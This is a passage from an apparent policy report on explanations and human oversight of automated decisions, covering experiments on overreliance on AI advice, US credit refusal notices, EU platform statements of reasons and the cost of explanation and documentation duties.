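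Reading more carefully did not reliably help either. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. Long written explanations held people's attention best and were also the most persuasive. Participants with no previous experience of AI who read them switched in 76.7% of cases where the AI was right and 73.3% where it was wrong. They responded to the presence of an argument and hardly at all to its quality. Participants with experience of AI were harder to mislead, but they also rejected more of its good advice.

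### Where explanations do help

Explanations have helped people catch errors in some experiments. In the clearest recent case, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, which tests logical reasoning. The AI answered six correctly.

| What participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
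| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Prediction and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

In this study, people given AI-written explanations accepted more of the AI's correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were also more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%. With 20 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain, and the paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, which looks like a copying error. Even so, a 24-point gain in accuracy is hard to attribute to chance.

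The same team had given visual puzzles to 100 other people and found no such benefit. People who saw AI-written explanations corrected only 16.2% of wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's probabilities. However, the differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance.

The two tasks differ in how easily a reader can check an explanation. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so someone who reads "this must follow from the second sentence" can look at the second sentence. A written account of a visual pattern is much harder to compare with the picture. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that explanations help mainly when they let a person verify the answer. A 2023 experiment by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues supports this. People solved mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when checking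 the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze.

This may also explain why some heat maps work. In 2024, Julian Senoner and colleagues reported that factory workers inspecting electronic products and radiologists reading chest X-rays were more accurate with heat maps than with the AI's score alone. When a map marks a possible scratch on a circuit board, the worker can look there and check. The maps in the clinicians' trial marked areas that the model had used, but the clinicians had to work out for themselves that low bone density was no reason to diagnose pneumonia.

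Explanations can sometimes help even people without training to recognise that a prediction is wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* tested members of the public reading radiology reports. When the reader and the AI were both wrong, readers moved towards the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation for its wrong one. The explanation apparently gave them something to reason about that the prediction alone had not.

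This suggests that the usual display of SHAP shares leaves out what the loan officer needs to check the score. "Debt: −30" shows how the model used the debt figure, but not whether the figure is right. A display that read "Debt: £9,000, from a credit report of 3 March" would let the officer compare the figure with the applicant's latest bank statement. Providers could test such displays as Cohen and colleagues tested theirs, by counting the wrong scores that officers correct.

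Explanations can also help an overseer who rejects an AI's advice too often. If a hospital's doctors ignore a warning system that is usually right, anything that persuades them to listen will save lives on balance. Persuading them is a reasonable aim, but it is closer to promoting the system than to overseeing it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a more selective approach, in which the AI gives supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, so that the explanations are less likely to lead an already trusting user to follow the AI's mistakes.

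### What else could help an overseer

An overseer with limited time mainly needs to know which cases to check. A model's reported confidence could help with this if it tends to be lower in the cases the model gets wrong. Calibration, the usual requirement, doesn't guarantee that. It means only that when the model reports 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. A model that is right in 66% of cases and reports 66% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the overseer tell which cases are wrong.

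Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people's accuracy depends on whether an AI is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which matters more here. Their 110 participants watched coloured dots move across a screen for three seconds and chose the most common of four colours. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. Four versions of the AI were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People working with the version whose confidence was uninformative ended up 67% accurate, while those working with the version whose confidence separated the answers almost perfectly reached 78%. People also reached 78% with a fifth version that was right only 55% of the time but whose confidence was just as informative.

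Simple arithmetic shows why. People in the best 66% group were right 53% of the time on their own. If they had taken the AI's answer whenever it was right and relied on themselves otherwise, they would have reached

$$0.66+0.34\times0.53\approx0.84$$

assuming that they did as well as usual on the cases the AI got wrong. They achieved most of the possible improvement, without any explanation.

Real models' confidence is seldom this informative. Li and Steyvers also told people the right answer after each of 100 rounds, so they could learn how far to trust the model's confidence. A loan officer doesn't find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Showing probabilities also didn't improve accuracy in the LSAT test, where people could have worked through the argument instead. Probabilities seem most useful when the overseer can't easily check the reasoning.

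A bank could go further and let the model decide the cases in which its confidence is high. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5% if a computer had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top choice was well ahead and otherwise kept the person's answer. The people who saw the probabilities were 60.5% accurate. In the EU, however, removing the officer from the high-confidence cases would make those decisions solely automated, and applicants refused this way would gain the GDPR's right to an explanation.

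Overseers can also be told where a model fails, which depends on documentation. In their 2023 hotel and bird experiments, described above, Ángel Cabrera and colleagues showed some participants how accurate the AI was on particular types of case. They found that these descriptions could raise accuracy, partly by helping people recognise the AI's failures. The instructions for use required by Article 13 of the AI Act should contain this kind of information. An officer who knows that the model does badly with self-employed applicants has a reason to read their files closely, whatever the explanation beside each score.

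Many researchers recommend making people decide before they see the AI's output. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other designs that force people to think. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, although participants liked them less. However, people who decide first become attached to their own answers. In the dropout study, the longer participants had spent on their first choice, the less willing they were to change it, and they kept about half of their wrong answers even after the AI gave them the right ones.

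A randomised trial by Daniel Paravisini and Antoinette Schoar at a Colombian bank offers some evidence on having people decide before they see a score. Committees assessing loans to small businesses worked harder and reached more decisions even when they only expected to see a credit score later. Expecting a score may therefore discourage careless judgement, whereas people who see it first may copy it.

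Article 14 requires a second person's confirmation in its most sensitive case. When a system identifies someone by biometric data such as their face, the deployer may not act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for policing and migration. Separate confirmation matters because people readily take agreement as proof when two assessments come from the same source, as the used-car experiment showed. Two officers who both look at the model's explanation first are not fully independent.

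### From the laboratory to the office

Most of this evidence comes from people recruited online, who judged strangers' cars or incomes for a few pounds and faced no consequences for mistakes. Professionals know more, often have information that the model lacks, and may have to answer for their mistakes. They are also busier and see thousands of cases. These experiments could therefore overstate or understate how much explanations would help in a particular office.

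Oversight is probably harder in practice than in experiments, partly because errors are rarer. Experimenters usually make the AI wrong in 25 to 40% of cases so that they have enough mistakes to study. A bank would not knowingly use a model that bad. Suppose its model is right 95% of the time and the loan officer catches 40% of the errors, about the same share as people caught in the used-car study. In 1,000 cases, the officer corrects 20 of 50 wrong scores. If the officer also overrules more than 20 of the 950 right ones, or about 2%, oversight produces more mistakes than it removes. In the used-car study, people overruled between a quarter and a third of the right advice. Officers would surely defer more to a better model, but they would probably also miss more of its errors.

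Child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, show that overseers can catch some of a model's errors in practice. A model scores calls reporting abuse or neglect, and staff decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault once gave some calls the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it needed a supervisor's approval. Staff had their own information about the call and the family, so they could judge the case independently of the score.

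Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues reported in 2024 that giving judges an understandable risk score did not significantly improve their bail decisions. Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly chose which criminal cases came with the score, a simple points system based on facts such as the defendant's age and record. The study did not test whether adding an explanation to an opaque score helps, but it counts against the idea that opacity is the main obstacle to good oversight.

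Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues found a more encouraging case when they observed radiologists in three departments of an American hospital. The AI tools provided little explanation of their results. The radiologists in only one department regularly combined the AI's findings with their own, by questioning each disagreement and going back to the scan. Better explanations might have made that work quicker, but the radiologists would still have needed time to do it.

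Overseers often have little time for each decision. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's marking of student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn the AI's strengths and weaknesses, or to concentrate on borderline cases. A bank could similarly send its officers the cases with scores closest to its cutoff.

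Faas and colleagues build on an account that sets four conditions for effective oversight. An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which tiredness can undermine), and the motivation to do the job properly. An explanation can contribute to the overseer's knowledge, but the employer has to supply most of the rest. Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

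From 2014 to 2019, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks had the authority to change the category but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Critics of the system attributed this to a lack of time, a fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Printing reasons beside each category might have weakened or strengthened that belief, but it would not have given the clerks more time or made it any safer to disagree.

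## What happens when reasons must be given for millions of decisions

In most experiments on oversight, each participant sees a few dozen explanations at most. Two laws already require reasons on a far larger scale. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit, and since 2023, large online platforms in the EU have had to give them when they remove a post, a product listing or an account. At this scale, software has to pick most of the reasons from prepared phrases.

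### What an American refusal letter must contain

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating, and added the duty to give reasons in 1976. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending in the United States, says in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that the duty is meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain each refusal. It is also meant to show applicants what to improve and let them object if the lender relied on wrong information.

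The letter is called an *adverse action notice*. Lenders also owe one when they close an account or refuse to raise a credit limit. Regulation B contains the detailed rules, and the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* contains the official interpretation. The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to send the notice, which must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just write that the applicant's score was too low. They must also accurately describe factors the lender considered. The rules set no fixed number of reasons, but according to the official interpretation, more than four are unlikely to help.

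The duty applies whether a model or a person made the decision. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passed scoring and a loan officer then refused her, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If both the model and the officer assessed a borderline case, the reasons must come from both. American lenders therefore can't escape the duty by adding a human reviewer, as a company sometimes can under the GDPR.

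In other ways the rules require little. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, and under the interpretation it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The refused borrower in the loan example could get a letter that listed her income and debts as the reasons, with no mention of £33,000. Regulation B also comes with a sample form on which lenders can tick standard reasons. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) lists several of them, including "length of employment", "unable to verify income" and "no credit file".

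### From a score to a few reasons

With a simple scorecard, the lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for a comparison group and report the biggest shortfalls. Under the official interpretation, that group can be either applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark or all applicants. The choice of group can change which reasons the letter gives. Suppose a man scores 290 on a scorecard with a pass mark of 350.

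| Factor | His points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 120 | 150 | 155 |
| Existing debt | 110 | 125 | 160 |
| Time at address | 60 | 80 | 70 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 30 points short on income, 20 on time at address and 15 on debt. Compared with everyone, he is 50 points short on debt, 35 on income and 10 on time at address. A letter with two reasons would list income and time at address under the first method, and debt and income under the second, and either letter would comply.

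Complex models have no separate points to compare, because the effect of one factor can depend on another. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed a way round this in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. Their method, a relative of SHAP, compares the refused applicant with the profile of an approved one and divides the difference in score among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons in the letter. The bank later applied to patent the method.

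Grant Shanklin, Jiří Němeček and Asia Biega examine this procedure in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. In their example, four things raise an applicant's risk score, which is the logarithm of her odds of default. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit checks by other lenders add 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of her credit limit add 4, but only when they occur together. Like SHAP, the procedure splits this joint effect evenly, so history and credit use get 2 each. If the letter has room for two reasons, it will list missed payments and credit checks.

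Yet reducing her credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than fixing either factor named in the letter would. If the credit agency had recorded her credit use wrongly, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

Two standard tests of faithfulness also give different results for this example. Comprehensiveness replaces the factors in the letter with the approved applicant's values and ranks letters by how much the risk score falls. Sufficiency keeps the factors in the letter, replaces everything else, and ranks letters by how much of the added risk remains.

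| Reasons in the letter | Average share | Risk removed by fixing both | Risk left if only these two remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and credit checks | 2.75 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Credit use and missed payments | 2.5 | 7 | 3 |
| Credit use and short history | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The comprehensiveness test ranks the second letter highest, while the sufficiency test ranks it lowest and the first letter highest. All three letters describe the same model, and neither test contains a mistake. The rankings differ because comprehensiveness checks whether the listed factors would have made the most difference if they had been better, while sufficiency checks whether those factors are enough to account for the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the problem is general, and construct a single model output for which three published tests each rank a different explanation highest.

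Congress wanted applicants to be able to correct errors and improve their credit, so the first claim seems more useful in a refusal letter. But checking factors one at a time doesn't always work either. If a model penalizes an applicant when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing one changes nothing, so neither factor would appear in the letter. A lender could also test pairs. With 40 factors, that means 40 single changes and 780 pairs, or 820 runs of the model for each refused applicant, which a computer can easily handle.

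The explanation also depends on which approved applicant the rejected one is compared with. Nair and colleagues illustrate their method with someone who is better than three quarters of people on every factor. Such a comparison can pick out weaknesses that wouldn't have stopped the rejected applicant from getting a loan. Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing her with someone close to the pass mark, partly because one of the accepted scorecard methods does so and partly because she wants to know where she fell short of approval.

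### What became of the CFPB's guidance

As lenders adopted machine learning, some asked what the duty meant for models that nobody could explain. The CFPB answered in a 2022 circular that the duty was the same for every technology. A lender could not use an algorithm that prevented it from giving accurate reasons, and failing to understand its own model was no defence. The CFPB added in a footnote that lenders who used post-hoc explanations had to be able to check that those explanations were accurate, which might be impossible for less interpretable models.

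A second circular, from September 2023, dealt with stock reasons. In one example from the CFPB (2024), a model rejects an applicant because of her profession. The lender would probably break the law if its letter to her cited "insufficient projected income", even if it thought her profession affected her future income. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to disclose the type of shop.

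The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed on its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The legal duty didn't change, because the circulars only set out how the regulator read the law and never bound lenders. The Act, Regulation B and its official interpretation still require specific and accurate reasons, and the interpretation still warns lenders against ticking the nearest box on the form when the real reason isn't listed. But the explicit statement about validating post-hoc explanations is gone, so a lender could now try to argue that an unchecked approximation is accurate enough.

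Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that a 2026 rule made to the regulation from 21 July, none of which concerns the notices. The most important abolished the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking policy that hurt one group more than others. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the changes in court in October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Unless they win, the duty to give reasons will make up more of the regulation's remaining protection against discrimination.

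### What applicants do with the reasons

After fifty years of notices, there is little direct evidence of whether people understand them or get credit later because of them. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) cites analysts who argue that the notices are rarely actionable or consumer-friendly. This is plausible, since a letter can give "length of residence" as a reason without further explanation, but it is an argument rather than a measured result. A lender could measure the effect by randomly assigning applicants different wordings and checking a year later how many had corrected an error or obtained a loan.

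Indirect evidence suggests there are many errors to find. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, published a study in which 1,001 people reviewed their credit reports with expert help. About a quarter found a mistake that might affect their credit score, and about one in five had a report changed after disputing it. For roughly one in twenty, the correction raised the score enough to put them in a better risk category. Most people who receive a notice don't have expert help, and the study doesn't show how many participants would have found the mistakes without it.

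Information about credit can also change what people do. Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman reported in 2021 on an experiment with more than 400,000 American student loan borrowers. Emails telling borrowers they could look up their credit score made them slightly less likely to fall behind on payments. The borrowers hadn't recently been refused a loan, and the emails didn't explain a decision, so the result gives only mild support to the notices' educational aim.

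### Billions of statements from online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act contains a more detailed duty. Under its Article 17, a platform that restricts someone's content or account must send that person a "statement of reasons". *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what records of decisions should preserve, sets out the required contents. The platform has to state:

- what it restricted and, where relevant, in which countries and for how long
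- the facts and circumstances it relied on
- whether it used automated means
- the law or contract term that applies, and why the content falls under it
- how the user can challenge the decision

This goes well beyond an American notice. When a platform removes a listing, the seller should learn which rule it applied, why it thought the listing broke that rule, and where to complain. Platforms also send a version of the explanation without personal data to a public database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023.

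In September 2026 the European Commission counted 3,804,771,378 statements for the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Few of them resemble what most people think of as content moderation. Most come from a few marketplaces, according to *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly · 2023*, a website that summarises the official data. Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month.

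*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) analysed 156 million statements from the database's first two months and found that social media platforms also mostly used automation to detect and decide on rule-breaking content, though X, formerly Twitter, reported using none. One of the main reasons platforms gave was that content fell outside the "scope" of their service. A user who received only that phrase would not learn why the platform didn't want her post.

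*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. It checked their accuracy by comparing them with the platforms' own transparency reports. A considerable part of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. The comparison can't establish which record is wrong, or whether an individual user received a true reason. But if a platform can't report consistently whether it used automation, its answers to harder questions deserve some suspicion.

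*Automated Transparency* (2024), which examined 131 million statements from November 2023, puts part of the blame on the database's structure, which leaves platforms a lot of discretion over how much they disclose. These studies describe the first months of a new system, and platforms may have improved since. *Record Sufficiency*, from November 2026, still cites large differences between platforms' submissions. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) tries to make the entries more specific by using language models to match the database's categories with the platforms' own terms.

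A user may have received a specific message even if the database entry is vague. The platform may have quoted her post and the exact rule to her, then left both out of the public entry. Researchers would need to collect the original messages to find out, for instance from volunteers who forward them.

### Answers to people who ask

Companies have far fewer explanations to write under the GDPR, because they owe them only on request. For a study reported in 2020, Jacob Dexe, Jonas Ledendal and Ulrik Franke had customers of seven insurers ask how the companies set their premiums. Together, the insurers had at least 90% of the Swedish home insurance market. Some answers listed factors, some described the logic and some gave examples. At least three answers probably came too late to comply with the law.

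In 2022, Dexe and other colleagues extended the test to 26 insurers in five countries and again found shortcomings and omissions. They also noticed that differences between translations of the GDPR could lead companies to interpret the duty differently.

Both studies are about insurance prices and predate the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, which made it much clearer what explanation a company owes. Repeating them now would show whether the judgment has changed insurers' answers. They still show that volume alone can't account for bad explanations, because an insurer that receives a handful of requests has time to answer each of them properly.

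### How reasons turn into boilerplate

If a bank refuses 5,000 people because they were recently bankrupt, it should send all of them the same sentence, so repetition isn't a fault in itself. A reason is boilerplate when the applicant would have received the same words even if the model had relied on something else.

Lenders have several incentives to write that way. A phrase from an official form feels safer than one the company's own lawyers have to defend. A broad phrase is also harder to prove wrong, because "income" is true of almost any model that uses income. The American Act also gives a refused applicant no right to have the decision reviewed, so a lender may never learn that its reasons were useless.

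Large models also require lenders to compress many variables into a few reasons. If a lender sorts 1,000 variables into 40 printable reasons, each reason covers 25 variables on average. The phrase "purchasing history" might then cover purchases at a pawnshop, a nightclub and a late-night supermarket. The Wells Fargo procedure also groups variables, and some grouping is unavoidable because applicants don't want a letter that cites a variable by number. But whoever draws up the groups decides how much future applicants can learn.

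Language models could make boilerplate harder to spot. A bank could use one to write 50,000 letters that sound personal but contain the same two reasons.

The remedy is to test the process that selects the reasons, because nobody can review every letter. A lender could take a random sample of refusals, give each applicant average values on the factors in the letter, and run the model again. If the risk score hardly moves, the letter probably gave the wrong reasons. With 400 letters, the margin of error for the share of bad ones is at most

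$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{400}}\approx0.049$$

or about five percentage points. That is true whether the lender sends 50,000 letters a year or 50 million. Checking individual explanations at this scale therefore becomes a kind of documentation, with a test, a result and a date that a regulator can ask to see.

American examiners have asked for something close to this. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes car loan companies whose models sometimes used more than 1,000 variables. The companies had never confirmed that their method of choosing reasons was accurate. Examiners told them to test it, and the companies changed their procedures and reported on the tests. Before then, applicants may have been getting the wrong reasons, and none of them could have noticed.

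### What standard reasons can still do

Defenders of these duties reply that even a stock phrase can expose an error. Someone who has never been bankrupt can tell from the word "bankruptcy" on a refusal letter that the lender has the wrong file. This works best for facts the applicant can check, such as a missed payment or an unverified salary, and badly for a score the lender bought from someone else or a phrase as broad as "scope of service".

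The European Commission reports in *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. Independent dispute bodies have reviewed more than 1,800 cases about major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*.

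Neither figure is an error rate. At the 2026 pace, platforms would have issued about 15 billion statements in two years, and 50 million is a third of one percent of that. But most people never appeal, and those who take a case to an outside body presumably have better grounds than most. How much the reasons contributed is also unclear. A user can see that her video is gone without reading a statement, and the link to the complaint form may have helped her more than the explanation. The law requires both in the same message, so the totals don't show their separate effects.

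The better argument for standard reasons may be their influence on the people who build the models. According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, the American explanation rules have strongly shaped how lenders use algorithms. A developer who knows that every important factor may end up in a letter to a customer has a reason to leave out any that the lender would be ashamed to print. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited customers' credit because of purchases at places such as pawnshops and nightclubs. The company might have reconsidered that rule if it had been required to give thousands of customers those purchases as the reason.

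That discipline depends on lenders having to give specific reasons. If "purchasing history" is acceptable, a developer can keep nightclub purchases in the model without the lender having to give an embarrassing reason. The 2023 circular's examples were aimed at such vague phrases, so their withdrawal may affect how lenders design models more than how well applicants understand their letters.

Even specific letters can't reveal a bias that appears only across many cases, as the one in the American hospital software did. In the same round of work as their review of credit reasons, CFPB examiners used statistical analysis to find that credit card lenders' models contributed to worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants, although the lenders were already required to give each refused applicant reasons. The examiners then used automated tools to build alternative models that appeared to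 reduce the gaps while predicting about as well.

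## What explanation and documentation cost

American lenders give reasons for tens of millions of refusals a year, so a single letter can't cost much once a lender has a system for producing it. Building that system costs more, and so does documenting the model. Whether explaining individual decisions costs more than documenting the model depends mainly on how many decisions the organisation makes.

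| Cost | Who usually pays first | What makes it rise |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and updating the file | Provider | New versions of the model |
| Building and testing an explanation tool | Provider or deployer | New versions of the model |
| Answering requests | Deployer | People who ask |
| Overseers' time | Deployer | Decisions they review |
| Lost accuracy, if a readable model is worse | Deployer and affected people | Every decision |
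| Disclosure of secrets | Provider | How much outsiders learn, and who they are |

The file and the tool are mostly fixed costs, because a bank pays the same for them whether it refuses a hundred people or a million.

### The 2021 estimate for the AI Act

The best-known estimate of what the AI Act would cost predates the Act and comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). The researchers prepared it for the European Commission, based on five requirements in a 2020 policy paper. They imagined an average AI system worth €170,000 and split each requirement into small tasks. They took the time for each task from tables that the German government uses to cost its laws, and multiplied it by €32 an hour, the EU average wage in information and communication. Then they added the cost of extra staff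 and purchases.

| Requirement | Hours | Labour | Extra staff and purchases | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 | – | €2,763 |
| Documentation and records | 37 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information | 113 | €3,627 | – | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 343 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

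The extra €3,200 for documentation pays for a twentieth of a data officer's time. Most of the extra money for oversight pays for a tenth of the time of a data scientist, who would monitor the system as a whole. The table includes nothing for the time a loan officer spends on each application.

Renda and colleagues listed explaining individual decisions on request among the duties a law might impose, but did not estimate its cost separately. The closest item in their estimate is 30 hours for answering queries, which adds €960 to the yearly total. If 200 people asked why they had been refused, that would allow nine minutes for each.

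The estimate leaves out lawyers' fees, which vary too much between products, and most of the one-off cost of getting started. It also leaves out the cost of redesigning a system so that people can explain its outputs, because Renda and colleagues found little research on it. Companies they consulted thought €32 an hour was too low. But language models can now draft much of a technical file, so the writing is probably cheaper than it was in 2021, although somebody still has to run the tests and check the draft.

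The total of €29,277 is about 17% of the value of the imagined system, and that percentage caused a long argument. The Center for Data Innovation (2021), part of an American think tank that receives money from technology companies, used the study to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. CEPS (2021), the Brussels research institute that led the study, objected that critics had applied the 17% to all investment in AI. The study assumed that only a tenth of systems would be high-risk. Even for those, the full 17% applied only if a company was not already doing any of the required work. A bank that follows model risk management rules already does much of it.

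### Fifteen seconds a letter

American agencies must estimate how much paperwork their rules create, so they have published cost estimates for adverse action notices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares enforcement of the CFPB's Regulation B, estimated in 2024 that the creditors it oversees send 92.9 million notices a year. It allowed 15 seconds of staff time for each notice, plus 45 minutes a year for each of 530,762 creditors to set up and monitor their procedures. The total labour cost is $38.4 million, or about 41 cents a notice.

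Fixed costs make up half of that. At the FTC's average wage of $48.90 an hour, each creditor pays about $37 a year for setup and monitoring, plus 20 cents per notice. A shop that refuses credit to ten people pays almost $4 per notice, while a lender that refuses 10,000 pays about 21 cents.

The Federal Reserve Board's *Supporting Statement for the Recordkeeping and Disclosure Requirements* (2025) covers 706 lenders that send an average of 8,126 notices each. It allows 0.004 hours a notice, again about 15 seconds, but assumes the work involves more managers and lawyers, which raises the cost to 28 cents a notice. The Board took its method from the CFPB, and the FTC also shares estimates with the CFPB, so the similar times aren't independent estimates. The Board asked for public comment on its figures and received none.

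Fifteen seconds is enough to issue a notice when software has already picked the reasons, but not to work out why a model with 1,000 variables refused someone or to test whether the software picks the right reasons. The FTC also leaves out work that lenders would do anyway and treats printing costs as minimal. First-class postage was 73 cents at the time, which was more than the labour cost of each notice.

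### What governments expect to save

Recent official figures mostly describe the savings from weaker rules. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) predicted that its proposals on data, cybersecurity and AI could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Lighter duties for small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps, including simpler technical documentation, account for a much smaller part, with an expected saving of at least €225 million a year (Eunews, 2025).

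The €225 million saving would pay for about 51,000 complete files every year at the 2021 price of €4,390 each, and simplifying a file would save only part of that price. Either the Commission now thinks that files cost far more than its own study found, or most of the saving comes from other duties, such as running a quality management system.

The cost of the American label for predictive hospital software is even harder to estimate. HHS, the US health department, said that its plan to cut back the certification of health records software would save developers more than 1.4 million hours in the first year, an average of up to 4,000 hours each. Becker's Hospital Review put the total saving at $1.53 billion. Both estimates are for the proposal, which went much further than the final rule, and they cover many requirements unrelated to AI as well as the label.

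Developers had already written labels for their existing tools, so abolishing the requirement saves them only the work of updating those labels and writing new ones for new tools. A forecast of developers' savings leaves out any time hospitals spend getting the same information themselves. If 300 hospitals each spend ten hours negotiating with one developer for facts it could have published once, they spend 3,000 hours in total.

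The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic Impact Statement* put the impact of its new privacy rules above $50 million, the level at which agencies must produce a full assessment. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) carried out that assessment for the agency in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*. In May 2025, after the agency had narrowed the rules on automated decisions, the news site CalMatters reported that staff had cut their estimate of the first-year cost from $834 million to $143 million and expected 90% of the businesses originally covered to fall outside the rules. The saving therefore came mainly from excluding businesses and the people they assess, so it doesn't show that explaining a decision had become cheaper.

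The original assessment by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) quantified only the benefits of less cybercrime, which it predicted would be worth $1.5 billion to businesses in 2027 and almost $19 billion a year on average over ten years. The agency described greater transparency and less discrimination in words because it could not find reliable information to put a figure on them. The assessment therefore included no quantified benefits to compare with the cost of the automated decision rules.

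Britain's headline figure for its 2025 data law, a gain of £10 billion to the economy over ten years, covers the whole law, including its provisions on digital identity and a national map of underground pipes and cables. It therefore can't show whether the new rules on automated decisions are worth their cost. An earlier evidence report on AI regulation, published by the UK government, criticised estimates that count only compliance costs. Such estimates miss the extra burden on small firms, the share of the cost that companies pass on to customers, and any effect on consumers' trust.

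### What companies say they spend

Almost all these figures are forecasts, and the people who surveyed companies were often selling something or opposing a law. EAIF (2025), which speaks for European AI companies, said that earlier studies had found it would take at least 12 months to implement the standards for the AI Act, and that this was too long for start-ups. It asked for a delay of 12 to 24 months, and the Omnibus later gave most high-risk systems a 16-month delay. But the 12-month estimate doesn't separate waiting time from staff time, and a year of waiting for an auditor costs much less than a year of two engineers' work.

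Companies can report very different GDPR compliance costs in different surveys. Renda and colleagues cite one from Dublin in which nine out of ten small and medium-sized firms had spent €5,000 to prepare. In another, by the privacy software company DataGrail, 74% of such firms had spent more than $100,000. The firms surely differed, but DataGrail also had an interest in making manual compliance look expensive.

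The most quoted figure for the cost of a single request comes from the research and consulting company Gartner, which found in a 2019 survey that answering a person's request for their own data costs about $1,400 on average. Staff may have to search years of emails to answer one. Explaining one loan refusal should take much less work if the bank kept the application and the version of the model it used.

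### A worked comparison

The figures in this example are illustrative. A bank makes 100,000 decisions a year and refuses 20,000 people. If 1% of those refused ask why and each answer costs €80, the bill is

$$200\times€80=€16{,}000$$

At €32 an hour, €80 pays for two and a half hours of work. If the bank instead sends everyone it refuses an automatic notice at €0.50, the notices themselves cost €10,000, but the bank also needs software to pick the reasons and staff to test it. Suppose these cost €90,000 and last three years, or €30,000 a year.

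| Duty | 20,000 refusals | 200,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, at the 2021 price | €4,390 | €4,390 |
| All five requirements, at the 2021 price | €29,277 | €29,277 |
| Explanations on request | €16,000 | €160,000 |
| Automatic notices, with the tool | €40,000 | €130,000 |

Producing only the file costs the least, but without the testing and data work behind it, the file would protect few people. When each bank pays for all five requirements, documentation costs more than answering requests at the smaller bank and much less than answering them at the larger one.

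The choice between requests and automatic notices turns on the share of people who ask. With $N$ refusals, the two cost the same when that share is

$$r=\frac{0.50N+30{,}000}{80N}$$

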